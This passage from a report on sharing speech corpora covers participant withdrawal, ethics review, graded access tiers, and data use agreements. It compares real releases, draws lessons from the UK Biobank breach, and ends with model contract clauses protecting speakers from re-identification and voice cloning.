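If a speaker asks to be removed from a corpus, the custodian can delete the master copy of their recordings and leave them out of later versions, but copies that others have downloaded are harder to remove. With an open download, the custodian often has no record of who has the files, and a CC BY licence can't be revoked for people who follow its terms. With controlled access, the custodian has a list of recipients and can tell them to delete the recordings. In both cases, deleting the recordings doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned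 from the voice.

Withdrawal is harder to carry out in group recordings. If one GroupAffect-4 participant withdrew, deleting that person's lapel channel would leave the same voice on the room microphone and faintly on the other three channels. The custodian might have to withdraw the whole session, including the speech of people who still wanted to take part. The consent form should state whether the custodian will remove only the participant's lapel channel or the whole session.

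If a team destroys the list linking names to recordings to protect participants, it can no longer tell which files belong to someone who asks to withdraw. A fair arrangement is to wait a few weeks after the recording before releasing the data, and to remind participants during that time that they can still withdraw completely.

### Who reviews the plan

At American universities, an institutional review board normally assesses the consent form and the data-sharing plan. In Europe, an ethics committee does similar work, and the GDPR requires a written impact assessment when processing is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation's data protection officer, if it has one, advises on that assessment.

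Private companies may have no such outside check. Malo and colleagues cite concerns that firms running trials on digital samples, such as voices, can fall outside both the Common Rule and US Food and Drug Administration oversight. GroupAffect-4's consent terms were reviewed by its company's legal department, which can judge whether a release is lawful but also protects the company's interests. A company like this could also ask a university partner's ethics committee to review the sharing plan.

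The ethics board reviewing a speech corpus should see the speaker-matching results and the list of files in each access tier along with the consent form. Later users of coded data may not need their own review, so the first board could be the only one that considers what happens to the recordings.

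## Choosing an access tier for each part of a corpus

A custodian can put different parts of a corpus in different access tiers. For example, they can publish average loudness figures online but share the recordings those figures came from only under a contract. It makes sense to put each file in the least restrictive tier that its risks allow, because every condition takes some researchers time to meet and excludes others.

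### Seven tiers

The table lists the tiers from loosest to strictest, with ratings for each against the three kinds of attacker: the bulk collector (or marketer), someone looking for one particular person, and the acquaintance. The ratings are judgements based on what each check involves.

| Tier | What the custodian checks | Bulk collector | Seeker of one person | Acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
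| Open download | Nothing | No obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| Click-through terms | An email address, at most | Stops simple automatic copying | Almost no obstacle | Almost no obstacle |
| Request with a stated purpose | Affiliation and intended use | Strong obstacle | Has to lie about the purpose | Weak obstacle if the acquaintance is a researcher |
| Credentialed user | Identity, sometimes training | Strong obstacle | Has to lie under a verified name | Weak obstacle if the acquaintance is a researcher |
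| Committee review with institutional signature | The project, the team and the employer's agreement | Strong obstacle | Has to deceive a committee and an employer | Strong obstacle if the committee asks about personal ties |
| Secure system | The same, plus every file that enters or leaves | Very strong obstacle | Strong obstacle if outside recordings can't enter | Can still recognise a voice |
| Never released | Not applicable | Needs a leak or a theft | Needs a leak or a theft | Only the project's own staff can listen |

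Open download involves no wait and loses no users, but the custodian can never call the files back.

Accepting click-through terms takes minutes. TalkBank, a large archive of recorded conversation, uses a version of this tier for much of CHILDES, its child-language collection. According to TalkBank's *Data Access Levels*, users register with an email address and password, then confirm by email. The custodian can then write to them if something goes wrong, but registration won't delay anyone determined, since a new email account is free.

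A request with a stated purpose usually takes days or weeks. To join TalkBank's *DementiaBank*, a collection for studying communication in dementia, researchers register, read the rules, and email their affiliation and a brief statement of how they would use the data. Under TalkBank's *Ground Rules*, students can't apply on their own, and a faculty adviser has to join first and take responsibility for them. TalkBank's *AphasiaBank Data Access Levels* limits student access to less than a year, so a doctoral student whose thesis takes four years will have to keep renewing. The same page leaves two AphasiaBank corpora open to anyone who registers, which shows that even a clinical archive can set different rules for different corpora.

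Credentialed users have proved their identity to a repository, and some repositories also require a course on handling data about people. Users complete these steps once and can then apply for many datasets, so the process mainly delays newcomers.

Committee review makes an employer accountable as well as the applicant. A university or company signs the agreement, and its contracts office may need weeks or months to approve the wording. Independent researchers may have nobody who can sign for them. But the committee can ask whether anyone on the applicant's team knows any of the participants, which matters most when participants come from one workplace or town. If that workplace is a university, an affiliation check does almost nothing to exclude the participants' colleagues, because they have university email addresses.

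In a secure system, researchers log in to computers that the custodian controls, run their analyses there and take away only results that staff have checked. Staff can refuse to load outside recordings, so an attacker has no recordings of known speakers to compare with the corpus. Blocking playback would also prevent researchers from recognizing the voices of people they know, but they could then never listen for the software's mistakes. The machines and the checking cost money, and researchers who train large speech models may not get the software or computing power they need.

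A court can demand data from an approved recipient in any of these tiers. US researchers whose project holds a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health can refuse to disclose identifying information in legal proceedings unless the participant agrees or a law requires disclosure. People who download from TalkBank any data covered by a certificate agree to uphold the same protection.

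### How existing releases sort their files

Recent releases divide their files in quite different ways. *REALITYTEST* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, contains 3,152 things people typed or said to find out whether they were talking to an AI system. *PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) describes short speech tasks by 400 older adults, half of whom have dementia or mild cognitive impairment. *A 1000-hour EEG–EMG–audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (Sato, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026) presents JapanEEG, which combines brain and muscle signals with lapel-microphone speech from three men. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) contains estimates of 49 employees' facial expressions, made using office cameras over 30 months. It has no audio, but a speech project could copy the way its data are divided into clearly graded levels.

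| Release | Open | Restricted | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Audio and text | Nothing | Nothing |
| RealityTest | Typed questions and scenarios | Recordings with their transcripts | Individual demographic details |
| PROCESS-2 | Analysis code | Audio, transcripts, ages, diagnoses and test scores, all in one tier | Names and other direct identifiers |
| JapanEEG | Analysis code | Disguised speech, transcripts, brain and muscle signals | Original speech |
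| Bridge2AI-Voice | Documentation | Features for credentialed users; audio through a committee | Speaker embeddings |
| WELD | A small demonstration sample | Hourly averages under an agreement; finer data case by case | Video and face embeddings |

Of these six, only Bridge2AI-Voice offers original recordings in a stricter tier than the features computed from them. Credentialed users who sign an agreement can download the features from PhysioNet, a repository for biomedical data. For the recordings, PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse* (2026) directs applicants to an access committee. Applicants need their institution's signature and receive the files through Synapse, a separate platform. By PhysioNet's count, 24 publications cite Bensoussan and colleagues, which suggests that a dataset can attract plenty of interest without openly releasing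 its recordings.

Files can change tier between versions. In version 4.0, Bensoussan and colleagues released 51 fields for the first time, mostly free-text answers, after reviewing each value and replacing identifying details. They kept some fields, including details of medication and substance use, for controlled access. The same version added each participant's state or province. Only 23 of the 1,370 participants completed the protocol in Spanish, so combining language and state may narrow the identity of one of them to very few people. A custodian should recheck the whole participant table whenever a column is added.

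PROCESS-2 puts all its data in one access tier. Applicants state their affiliation and intended use, sign an agreement, and receive everything through Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. This is easy to run, but researchers who need only the transcripts have to apply for the recordings too. Pahar and colleagues' own tests suggest that many researchers could do without the recordings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their best model for telling patients from healthy speakers scored 0.85 using manual transcripts. The best score from acoustic measurements was 0.70, while the same type of simple model scored 0.76 using transcripts of the same task. Participants named animals, listed words beginning with P and described a picture, so they had little reason to talk about themselves. The team could probably have put these transcripts in a looser tier without much added risk, provided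 they released only a broad age band with the diagnoses.

JapanEEG's custodians disguised the speech and also restricted access to it. Applicants give their name, institutional email address and purpose through Harvard Dataverse, a research repository, and Sato and colleagues normally decide within two weeks. In their matching test, the attacker disguised the known recordings in the same way as the released ones. The equal error rate was 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 14% for the original speech. They do not report testing an attacker who retrained the software on disguised voices or combined a person's recordings, and the corpus has at least 40 hours of speech from each man, so it was wise to keep access restricted. Withholding the original speech from everyone is harder to justify, because researchers who study voice quality cannot obtain it, however well their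 institution protects the files.

JapanEEG also shows that the licence of a reading text can loosen the access terms for recordings of it. Participants read some sentences from two existing speech corpora whose licences allow sharing. For those recordings and their transcripts, the original licences override the general ban on redistribution, subject to some protections for participants. A project that wants full control over its audio should check the licence of anything it asks people to read aloud.

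What participants agreed to can rule out a tier. Participants in *REALITYTEST* were told that any public data would be "aggregated in such a way that you cannot be identified", but the open files contain individual typed answers, grouped by session code. One typed question is unlikely to identify anybody, but a team that plans to publish individual answers should tell participants so. A licence can also allow more than the speakers agreed to. Muller and colleagues found that the licence for UGAkan, a corpus of Akan speech from Ghana, lets anyone reuse it, although its speakers agreed only to the training of speech recognition software.

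Access rules need to be consistent. According to Sun's abstract, access to WELD's hourly averages requires a data use agreement and review by an independent committee, but the table of data levels lists them as a public download. RealityTest describes its audio as open to "trusted collaborators" in one passage and to vetted researchers in another, so a researcher the team doesn't know can't tell whether to apply, even with a good proposal. A single list of files, with a tier beside each, would prevent both problems.

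WELD's strongest safeguard is that the company deletes video after 30 days and face embeddings after 90, so anyone who later steals the data or gets a court order for it can obtain only recent material. Few speech projects could do the same with original recordings, which often become more useful as analysis software improves, but they could delete speaker embeddings after a matching test.

Common Voice can make its whole corpus open because its volunteers record sentences for a public collection. A research project can do the same only if its speakers also chose to contribute to a public collection.

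### What restriction costs

One way to measure the cost is to ask how much speech a researcher can get without signing anything. Of the 61 corpora in CANDOR, 31 contain speakers with dysarthria. Muller and colleagues worked out how much of that material has an open licence, with and without the Speech Accessibility Project, a large English corpus under a restrictive agreement:

| Share under open licences | All 31 corpora | Without the Speech Accessibility Project |
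|---|---|---|
| Corpora | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Dysarthric speakers | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Hours of dysarthric speech | 8.2% | 31.2% |

The open corpora are mostly small, so using only open data excludes a far larger share of the speech than of the corpora. But the 8.2% figure depends heavily on one corpus, which supplies 1,236 of the 2,057 speakers. Muller and colleagues warn that the figures describe their collection, not the field. They add that counting all 61 corpora would mislead in the other direction, because about 61% are open but 28 of the open ones contain only healthy speakers.

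Nineteen of the 31 corpora, including a Tamil corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium (a US distributor of language data), forbid recipients to pass the recordings on. Those 19 corpora include 86.2% of the dysarthric speakers. As a result, CANDOR can't be offered as a single download, and anyone who wants to rebuild it has to approach each custodian.

The need for replication is a good argument for open data. A scientist who wants to check a published result needs the same recordings, and the people who decide on access are often the ones who published it. Sato and colleagues, for example, review the requests for JapanEEG themselves. An independent committee, like the one Sun describes, removes this conflict of interest but requires more administration. Custodians can also make some checks possible without releasing audio. Muller and colleagues plan to publish scrambled speaker codes for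 their training and test sets so that outsiders can confirm that no speaker appears in both.

Small laboratories lose more from restriction than large ones, which have contracts offices and existing agreements. An open demonstration sample helps small laboratories decide whether a corpus is worth the paperwork. Releasing trained models can extend some of the benefit to people without access to the recordings. The Speech Accessibility Project's agreement lets recipients publish models trained on its recordings, even for commercial use, if a model contains no more than a trivial part of the data. A model can memorise its training speech, so Muller and colleagues, who have not yet released any models, require a test for memorisation before release.

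Choosing a tier is hardest for rare languages. All 79 dysarthric speakers of Akan, Ga, Luganda and Swahili in CANDOR come from openly licensed corpora, so developers can start work straight away on languages that the speech recogniser in Muller and colleagues' baselines doesn't support. But only ten of those speakers speak Ga, and all ten have cerebral palsy. In a small community, knowing a speaker's language and condition might narrow the search to a handful of people before anyone compares a voice. Requiring a quick request, decided by people in the speakers' own country, might exclude bulk collectors while keeping most users.

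The main reply to the case for openness is that releasing too much is harder to correct than releasing too little. A custodian who starts with strict terms delays some research but can relax them a year later, whereas copies already released can't be retrieved. This is a good reason to restrict original audio at first, but a poor one for restricting instructions, code and coarse averages.

### A worked example with 60 speakers

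Suppose a university team records 60 of a town council's 500 employees. The participants meet in 15 groups of four and spend 40 minutes discussing invented problems. Each wears a lapel microphone and a wrist sensor and speaks for about ten minutes. They have agreed that simple measurements can be shared openly and everything else can be shared under controlled access.

Someone with recordings of all the staff could trust nearly every match, just as the attacker who searched for 40 speakers among 500 colleagues could. The team should therefore plan mainly for people who know the council.

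| Component | Tier | Reason | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, code and a session acted by the research team | Open | Contains no participant data | Naming the council or giving session dates |
| Speaking time and average loudness for each task | Open | Reveals little about a voice | Values for every frame: request |
| Pulse and skin conductance, timed from the start of the session | Open | Few outsiders hold named recordings to compare | A public collection of named smartwatch data: request |
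| Sex, age band and questionnaire answers | Request | Colleagues could single people out | Questions about health: committee |
| Pitch curves | Credentialed user | May identify speakers | A matching test close to chance: request |
| Checked transcripts | Credentialed user | Ordinary details can add up to a name | Set texts only: open |
| Lapel and room audio, spectrograms and MFCCs | Committee | Software can match the voices | Real workplace disputes or patients: secure system |
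| Disguised audio | Committee | Nobody has attacked it yet | Resisting a retrained attack on pooled speech: request |
| Passages about colleagues or health | Secure system | Harmful if a listener knows the speaker | Little research value: delete |
| Speaker embeddings, bystanders' speech and the list of names | Never released | Researchers don't need them | Consent from a bystander: committee |

The tier for the lapel audio is the hardest to choose. A secure system would be safer, but these discussions are about invented problems, and speech researchers couldn't use their own tools in that system. The committee should refuse applicants who work for the council or are close to someone who does. If it can't check this reliably, the audio should go in the secure system.

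Before the committee releases any audio, the team has to remove the passages reserved for the secure system. Becerra, Cobos and Daza (2026), in *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data*, replaced spoken names with silence of the same length. The same method would work for longer passages and keep the audio aligned with the wrist data. The team has to remove each passage from all four lapel channels, the room recording, the spectrograms and the transcript, because a copy left in any one of them would expose the passage.

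If all tiers use the same participant codes, anyone who recognises a voice can link it to the speaker's other files. The team could use different codes in each tier and give the conversion table only to researchers whose project needs it. This makes linking harder but doesn't prevent it, because anyone with the audio can measure how long each person spoke and find the matching row in the open table. A file should therefore go in the open tier only if it would do little harm with names attached. If council managers might judge staff by how much they talked, even speaking time should move to the request tier.

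Documentation can also identify people. For the four single-speaker corpora in CANDOR, Muller and colleagues restrict the institution, country and study protocol as tightly as the audio, because together these details would identify the speaker to anyone with the institution's patient list. The council study is a less extreme case, but its paper could still refer to "a public-sector employer" and omit the town.

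Recipients will also make new files from the corpus, and the team should decide in advance which tier those belong in. Muller and colleagues apply the strictest terms of every source to any file that still carries the source's words and manner of speaking. If one source forbids commercial use and another forbids cloud storage, a file made from both has both limits. Such a rule can easily fail. They built a set of synthetic Portuguese speech using voices from a corpus whose licence forbids sharing altered versions. Their own policy ruled this out, but their software checked only for limits on redistribution, commercial use, storage and retention, not alteration. They have never shared the set, so they didn't break the licence, and they have since added the missing check.

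## Writing and enforcing the data use agreement

In most restricted tiers, the files are stored on the recipient's computers, where the custodian can't see how they are used, so the custodian depends on the data use agreement. A good agreement states exactly what researchers may do with the recordings and gives the custodian grounds to act against anyone who violates it.

### The Bridge2AI agreement, clause by clause

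PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement* is a useful starting point because it is short and covers most of a recipient's duties. The text discussed here accompanies version 1.1 of the dataset and applies to the feature files, not the original recordings.

The purpose clause limits users to research, including commercial research. It doesn't define research or tie the user to one project, so someone who joined to study Parkinson's disease could move on to speech synthesis without asking again. This is convenient when the data are low-risk features, but a custodian sharing audio should name the project in the agreement.

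One researcher signs the agreement and takes responsibility for colleagues at the same institution. The institution doesn't sign, so the custodian has no contract with it to rely on if that researcher leaves or breaks the rules.

Users promise not to try to identify participants or do anything that could reasonably be expected to lead to identification. The second promise matters for voices because it covers a researcher who posts speaker embeddings online without trying to identify anyone. Users also may not contact participants or use the data in ways likely to harm or stigmatise them, their families or their communities.

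The transfer clause restricts the data to the research team. Collaborators elsewhere must complete their own agreement before receiving the data. The clause allows exceptions for disclosures required by law, audits for funders, sponsors or regulators, and service providers whose work is integral to the research. The user must bind any such recipient to equivalent confidentiality and security standards.

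The agreement calls for "state-of-the-art" security measures and adherence to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) standards for controlled-access genomic data, including any later updates. The NIH standards provide most of the practical guidance, since two laboratories could easily disagree about what counts as state of the art.

Users must immediately report any known or reasonably suspected breach, expressly including the identification of a participant. They must then take any reasonable steps the consortium sets to limit the harm.

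Finally, users must destroy the data when it stops being useful, when the agreement ends or when the provider asks, whichever comes first. They can keep copies to meet legal or audit requirements or "to preserve study integrity". This last exception is broad enough to let a laboratory keep everything indefinitely in case someone questions its results. A custodian sharing audio could instead archive each version itself and let recipients keep only checksums, short codes computed from each file that change if the file changes. Anyone repeating the study could then confirm they have the same recordings.

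All these duties also cover "enriched or derived data", so a user can't avoid them by sharing a transcript or a table of embeddings instead of the original files. But the agreement gives the provider no right to audit, specifies no penalty and has no clause about voices. It doesn't mention cloning, even though users could turn some of the released spectrograms back into speech.

### What shorter terms leave out

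RealityTest and GroupAffect-4 both restrict access to audio, and their published terms cover fewer topics. The last column is based on the summary in the GroupAffect-4 paper, so the full agreement may cover more.

| Subject | Bridge2AI | RealityTest | GroupAffect-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research, including commercial | Research and education, including AI development | Research only |
| Identifying participants | Banned | Banned | Banned |
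| Passing on the data | Banned, with exceptions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Security, breach notice, destruction | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Voice cloning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Audits and penalties | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The *REALITYTEST* clause against de-anonymisation also bans combining the dataset with other sources to infer "sensitive information", which, read literally, would stop a researcher from estimating a speaker's health. Yet the terms don't forbid using the recordings to train voice-cloning software, a risk the documentation warns about. The team promises to remove a participant's entries within 30 days of verifying a request, but recipients aren't obliged to delete their copies.

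According to the Speech Accessibility Project's *FAQ on using our data*, recipients agree to delete the recordings of anyone who withdraws, and staff email recipients when someone does.

Seikavandi and colleagues address the dangers of voice data most directly, by banning identification and voice cloning. They also warn against surveillance in their datasheet, but for the open tables this warning is only advice, because the CC BY licence lets people use the files for any purpose.

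### What recipients may do with a voice

A general ban on identification leaves honest researchers unsure whether several routine tasks are allowed. The most common is computing speaker embeddings, which researchers use to work out who spoke when or to check that nobody appears in both the training and the test data. Linking recordings can also expose errors in a corpus. Muller and colleagues compared sound files directly within a corpus of Akan speech and found 339 recordings shared among nine speaker codes. Three of the codes almost entirely duplicated others, so the team reduced the speaker count from 41 to 38. A ban on all linking would forbid such a check, whatever the method.

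The agreement should allow embeddings within the corpus but forbid comparing them with recordings from outside it, including recordings labeled only with codes. Recipients should protect the embeddings as they protect the audio and delete them after the analysis.

Training a speaker recognition system is harder to classify. Anyone who downloads Common Voice agrees not to try to determine the identity of its speakers. In a Mozilla forum thread, *Speaker IDs for Speaker Identification Model*, a developer asked whether this ruled out using the corpus to train such a system. The developer planned to train the model on clips that share a contributor code, then apply it only to unrelated recordings. The developer would not match contributors to outside audio, and noted that others had already published similar work.

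In its reply, the project encouraged a broad approach to privacy that would bar matching clips to group those from the same contributor. The person replying had not yet consulted the legal team, so this was not a formal ruling. One reason for caution is that people who contribute without logging in can have several codes, which a recognition system could link. But such a broad ban would also prohibit privacy research, such as Thiombiano and colleagues' tests of how much a location helps to single out a Common Voice speaker.

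A custodian can avoid this uncertainty with a separate clause on speaker recognition. There is a strong case for requiring permission to publish a network trained on the participants' voices, because publication could make them easier to match. If the custodian gives permission, the recipient should remove the final training layer, which has one output for each participant, before sharing the network.

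A data use agreement that bans voice cloning also needs to define it. Otherwise, someone could call any synthetic speech from a model trained on the corpus a clone, including a blend of a hundred voices that resembles nobody. A workable definition is synthetic speech that listeners or speaker recognition software would mistake for a particular participant's.

Even a well-defined ban can prevent useful research. To create more training data for a Portuguese speech recogniser, Muller and colleagues generated sentences in the voices of 367 donors, 347 of them from a single clinical corpus. An agreement could permit such work if participants had consented to it, the custodian approved it, and the synthetic recordings stayed under the same restrictions as the originals.

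Uploading audio to a commercial transcription service transfers it to another organisation, even if the researcher thinks of the service as a tool. The Speech Accessibility Project (2024) forbids distributing its data to a third party, which on a strict reading includes such a service. PhysioNet's agreement could allow the service as an integral service provider, but only if the researcher binds the company to equivalent standards. The service's ordinary terms may not meet those standards, particularly if they let the company keep recordings to improve its products.

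The safest choice is transcription software that runs on the researcher's own computer. Rented machines can also be acceptable. Muller and colleagues copy data to them for training, delete it afterwards and never put source audio in publicly accessible storage. An agreement that bans "the cloud" outright would prohibit this too.

### Models and other derived products

Few agreements explain what happens to things that recipients make from a corpus. Muller and colleagues found that only a minority of the 26 agreements and licences behind CANDOR dealt with this at all, so they wrote their own policy with three classes:

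| Class | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: recordings and close copies | Original audio, speech converted to another voice | Keeps the strictest terms of every source |
| B: trained models | Speech recognisers, adapters tuned to one patient | Releasable if the sources permit it and the model passes a memorisation test |
| C: summaries and methods | Statistics, corpus tables, code | Publishable |

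Converted speech belongs in class A because it keeps the original speaker's words, timing and pronunciation. If it were left out of class A, a recipient could get around the restrictions on audio by giving it a new voice. Restrictions can also carry over through the text. Five of CANDOR's synthetic sets contain no disordered speech, but the team can't share them because the sentences came from restricted transcripts.

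Class A covers material that preserves both the words and the speaker's characteristics. Speaker embeddings preserve mainly the speaker's characteristics, but they should follow the class A rule because the custodian is trying to protect the speaker's identity.

For models, CANDOR relies on the Speech Accessibility Project's agreement, which treats a model as a research result instead of data if it includes no more than a "de minimis" (trivially small) portion of the recordings. Recipients can keep publishing such models after the agreement ends. Among stricter sources, one limits use to scientific understanding and testing methods, and another extends its ban to "any derived data", which could include a model.

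PhysioNet's agreement is unclear about whether a trained model counts as derived data. If it does, the user can't publish the model and eventually has to destroy it. But the agreement also lets users seek intellectual property rights in later discoveries, which suggests that the drafters expected some products to leave the team. A laboratory shouldn't have to guess which reading applies after spending months training a model.

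The de minimis test has a weakness because it measures exposure as a share of the whole corpus. A model that could convincingly reproduce one of 1,236 speakers would expose less than 0.1% of them, but it would expose that person fully. The custodian should therefore apply the test to each participant separately.

Muller and colleagues have not yet reported a memorisation test. To test a speech recogniser, a tester could feed it noise and unfamiliar speech and look for sentences from the training transcripts in the output. To test a voice generator, the tester could produce thousands of samples and compare their embeddings with the participants'. Some would be similar by chance, so the tester should also compare the samples with the voices of people who weren't in the training data. If the samples resemble participants more often than those other people, the model has probably retained some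 participants' voices.

A model tuned to one person needs more care than a model trained on hundreds, because anyone who obtains it has only one possible participant to identify. For this reason, Muller and colleagues exclude adapters for the single-speaker corpora from their planned release.

### An exception for authorised testing

Taken literally, a ban on trying to identify participants also prohibits outsiders from measuring how easy they would be to identify. The custodian then has to rely on its own tests, and mistakes in them may go unnoticed. An outside test might also reveal someone who is unusually easy to recognise, as Muller and colleagues' test did.

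An agreement can allow re-identification testing with written permission. The application should list the software, the outside recordings and the people who will see the results. Testers don't need participants' names, because they can use second recordings from volunteers while someone at the custodian's institution keeps the record of which recordings match. They should publish rates for the group, never a list of matches, and give the custodian time to change the access tier before publication.

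Researchers also need protection when they recognise someone by accident. Bridge2AI users must report any identification immediately, but the agreement contains no assurance that an honest report won't count against them. A student who recognises a former teacher's voice might decide to keep quiet. The custodian should promise not to penalise accidental recognition if the researcher reports it promptly, tells nobody else and doesn't look for confirmation.

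### What happened at UK Biobank

The best-documented recent breach involved health records rather than voice recordings. UK Biobank holds genetic, lifestyle and medical data from 500,000 British volunteers. In April 2026 it found participants' data for sale on a consumer website owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that there were three listings and that at least one appeared to include every participant, The Next Web reported. The data had come from three research institutions in China with approved access, not from a hack.

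The UK Biobank health records listed for sale on Alibaba contained no names, addresses or dates of birth, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, said in Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* that Alibaba had removed the listings before any sales. He called the incident "a clear breach of the contract" and said that UK Biobank had suspended the institutions and individuals involved.

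DW reported that UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone, including researchers who had done nothing wrong, while it introduced a strict limit on the size of files users could take out. It also referred itself to the UK's data protection regulator. The disruption lasted for months. In November, the Chinese business news site Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that access would reopen in phases, with closer checks on researchers and institutions, more active monitoring and stronger penalties.

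The contract gave UK Biobank clear grounds to suspend people, but it didn't prevent the breach or retrieve any copies. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that custodians should keep overseeing data after they approve access, and that institutions should answer for what their researchers do with it. This is good advice for speech corpora, but it will be harder to follow because a recipient who matches voices on a private computer, unlike one who lists data for sale publicly, leaves no trace that the custodian can find.

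### Detecting and punishing misuse

Logs are most useful inside a secure system, where they can record which files a user opened, which programs they ran and what they exported. Once a recipient has downloaded the audio, the custodian's log shows only the download.

Limits on file size are a poor safeguard for voice data. GroupAffect-4's audio takes up about 23 gigabytes, so a limit would stop someone from removing all of it. But an embedding of 192 four-byte numbers takes up only 768 bytes, and a table of embeddings for all 40 participants would be about 31 kilobytes, smaller than many charts. Staff at a secure system therefore need to check a file's contents as well as its size.

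Audits can reveal careless handling outside a secure system. Each year, the custodian can ask for a list of the people with access, the location of every copy and any files made from the data. This may turn up a forgotten backup, or a former student who still has the recordings. It's unlikely to catch someone who hides a matching experiment. PhysioNet's agreement provides for audits by funders and regulators but not by the provider, and a custodian can add provider audits with one sentence.

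Watermarking can help trace a leak. The custodian adds a faint pattern to the audio, different for each recipient, and software later checks for it in any copy that appears online. Compression or voice conversion may damage the pattern, and even a faint signal could affect research on voice quality, so the custodian should test for both problems before using a watermark. Giving each recipient different participant codes is a simpler way to trace leaked tables, though a recipient can replace the codes. Neither method detects whether a recipient has matched voices to names, because a list of names contains no watermark. The Bridge2AI and RealityTest terms mention neither method, and the value of both for speech corpora remains largely untested.

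Penalties work best if the agreement lists them in advance. The custodian can suspend the researcher's access, require proof of deletion and inform the employer, the funder and the ethics committee. Losing access and having to explain why to an employer probably deters most academics more than a lawsuit, in which the custodian might struggle to put a price on the damage. Penalties should also be proportionate to the breach. If reporting a lost laptop a day late carries the same penalty as naming a participant, researchers will be slower to report lost laptops.

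A data use agreement doesn't bind someone who finds a leaked copy of the corpus, although privacy law may. Participants don't sign the agreement, so they may be unable to enforce it themselves. A custodian can ask a lawyer whether local law allows a clause that gives participants this right.

Speakers can sometimes rely on other laws. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors sued a company that sells synthetic voices. They alleged that anonymous clients had hired them through a freelance website, that one client had said the recordings were for academic research, and that the company had then sold clones of their voices. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the federal claims but let claims under the state's privacy and consumer protection laws go ahead. The dispute concerns paid recordings, not a shared corpus, but anyone who collects voices for "research" and later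 uses them commercially could face similar claims.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone naming a participant in a released speech corpus by matching their voice. The nearest examples are controlled tests like Muller and colleagues' and the identification of scientists from Anthropic's interview transcripts, which relied only on the words. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that corpora are safe, because a successful attacker would have little reason to publish the result and the custodian would have no way to notice. Without a record of harm to cite, custodians have to justify restrictions by what the software can do.

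### Model clauses

These clauses are a starting point for a lawyer. They are written for recipients who download close-talk audio after a committee has approved their project. The time limits are suggestions.

| Subject | Suggested wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | We will use the data only for the project in our application. | A change from disease detection to voice synthesis then needs a new decision. |
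| Signatures | Our institution and every person with access will sign. | Both the employer and the team members are bound. |
| Derived data | "Data" includes transcripts, features, embeddings and altered or synthetic speech made from the recordings. | Recipients can't avoid the rules by converting a file. |
| Identification | We will not try to identify or contact participants, or compare their voices with recordings from outside the corpus. | The ban covers links to other coded studies as well as to named people. |
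| Accidental recognition | If we recognise someone, we will tell only the custodian, within two working days. The custodian will not treat this as a breach. | People are more likely to report honest accidents. |
| Embeddings | We may compute speaker embeddings for the approved project and will delete them when the analysis ends. | Researchers can still separate speakers and check for duplicates. |
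| Speaker recognition | We will not train speaker recognition software on the data without written permission. | This settles the question that Common Voice's terms left open. |
| Cloning | We will not create speech that a listener or software would take for a participant, unless that person has consented and the custodian agrees. | Blended voices remain possible, as do speech aids that a participant wants. |
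| Outside services | We will not share the data outside the team. We may use a computing or transcription service only if its contract forbids it to keep the data, train on it or identify speakers. | Ordinary consumer accounts are unlikely to qualify. |
| Models | We will publish a model only after the custodian accepts tests that found no participant's speech or voice in its output. | The test protects each participant, however large the corpus is. |
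| Security | We will encrypt every copy, require two-factor login and keep a list of where the copies are. | The custodian can check these measures more easily than "state-of-the-art" security. |
| Breaches | We will report any known or suspected breach within 24 hours. | A deadline is clearer than "immediately". |
| Deletion | We will delete a participant's data within 14 days of a request, and all data when the project ends. We may keep checksums. | Backups may need a longer limit, which the agreement should state. |
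| Risk testing | We may test whether speakers can be identified if the custodian approves the plan in writing. We will report results to the custodian 90 days before publishing them. | Outsiders can find weaknesses without breaking the agreement. |
| Audits | Once a year, and after any suspected breach, the custodian may inspect our access records and list of copies. | The custodian doesn't have to wait for a funder to investigate. |
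| Penalties | For a serious breach, the custodian may end our access, require proof of deletion and inform our employer, funder and ethics committee. | Recipients know the consequences before they sign. |
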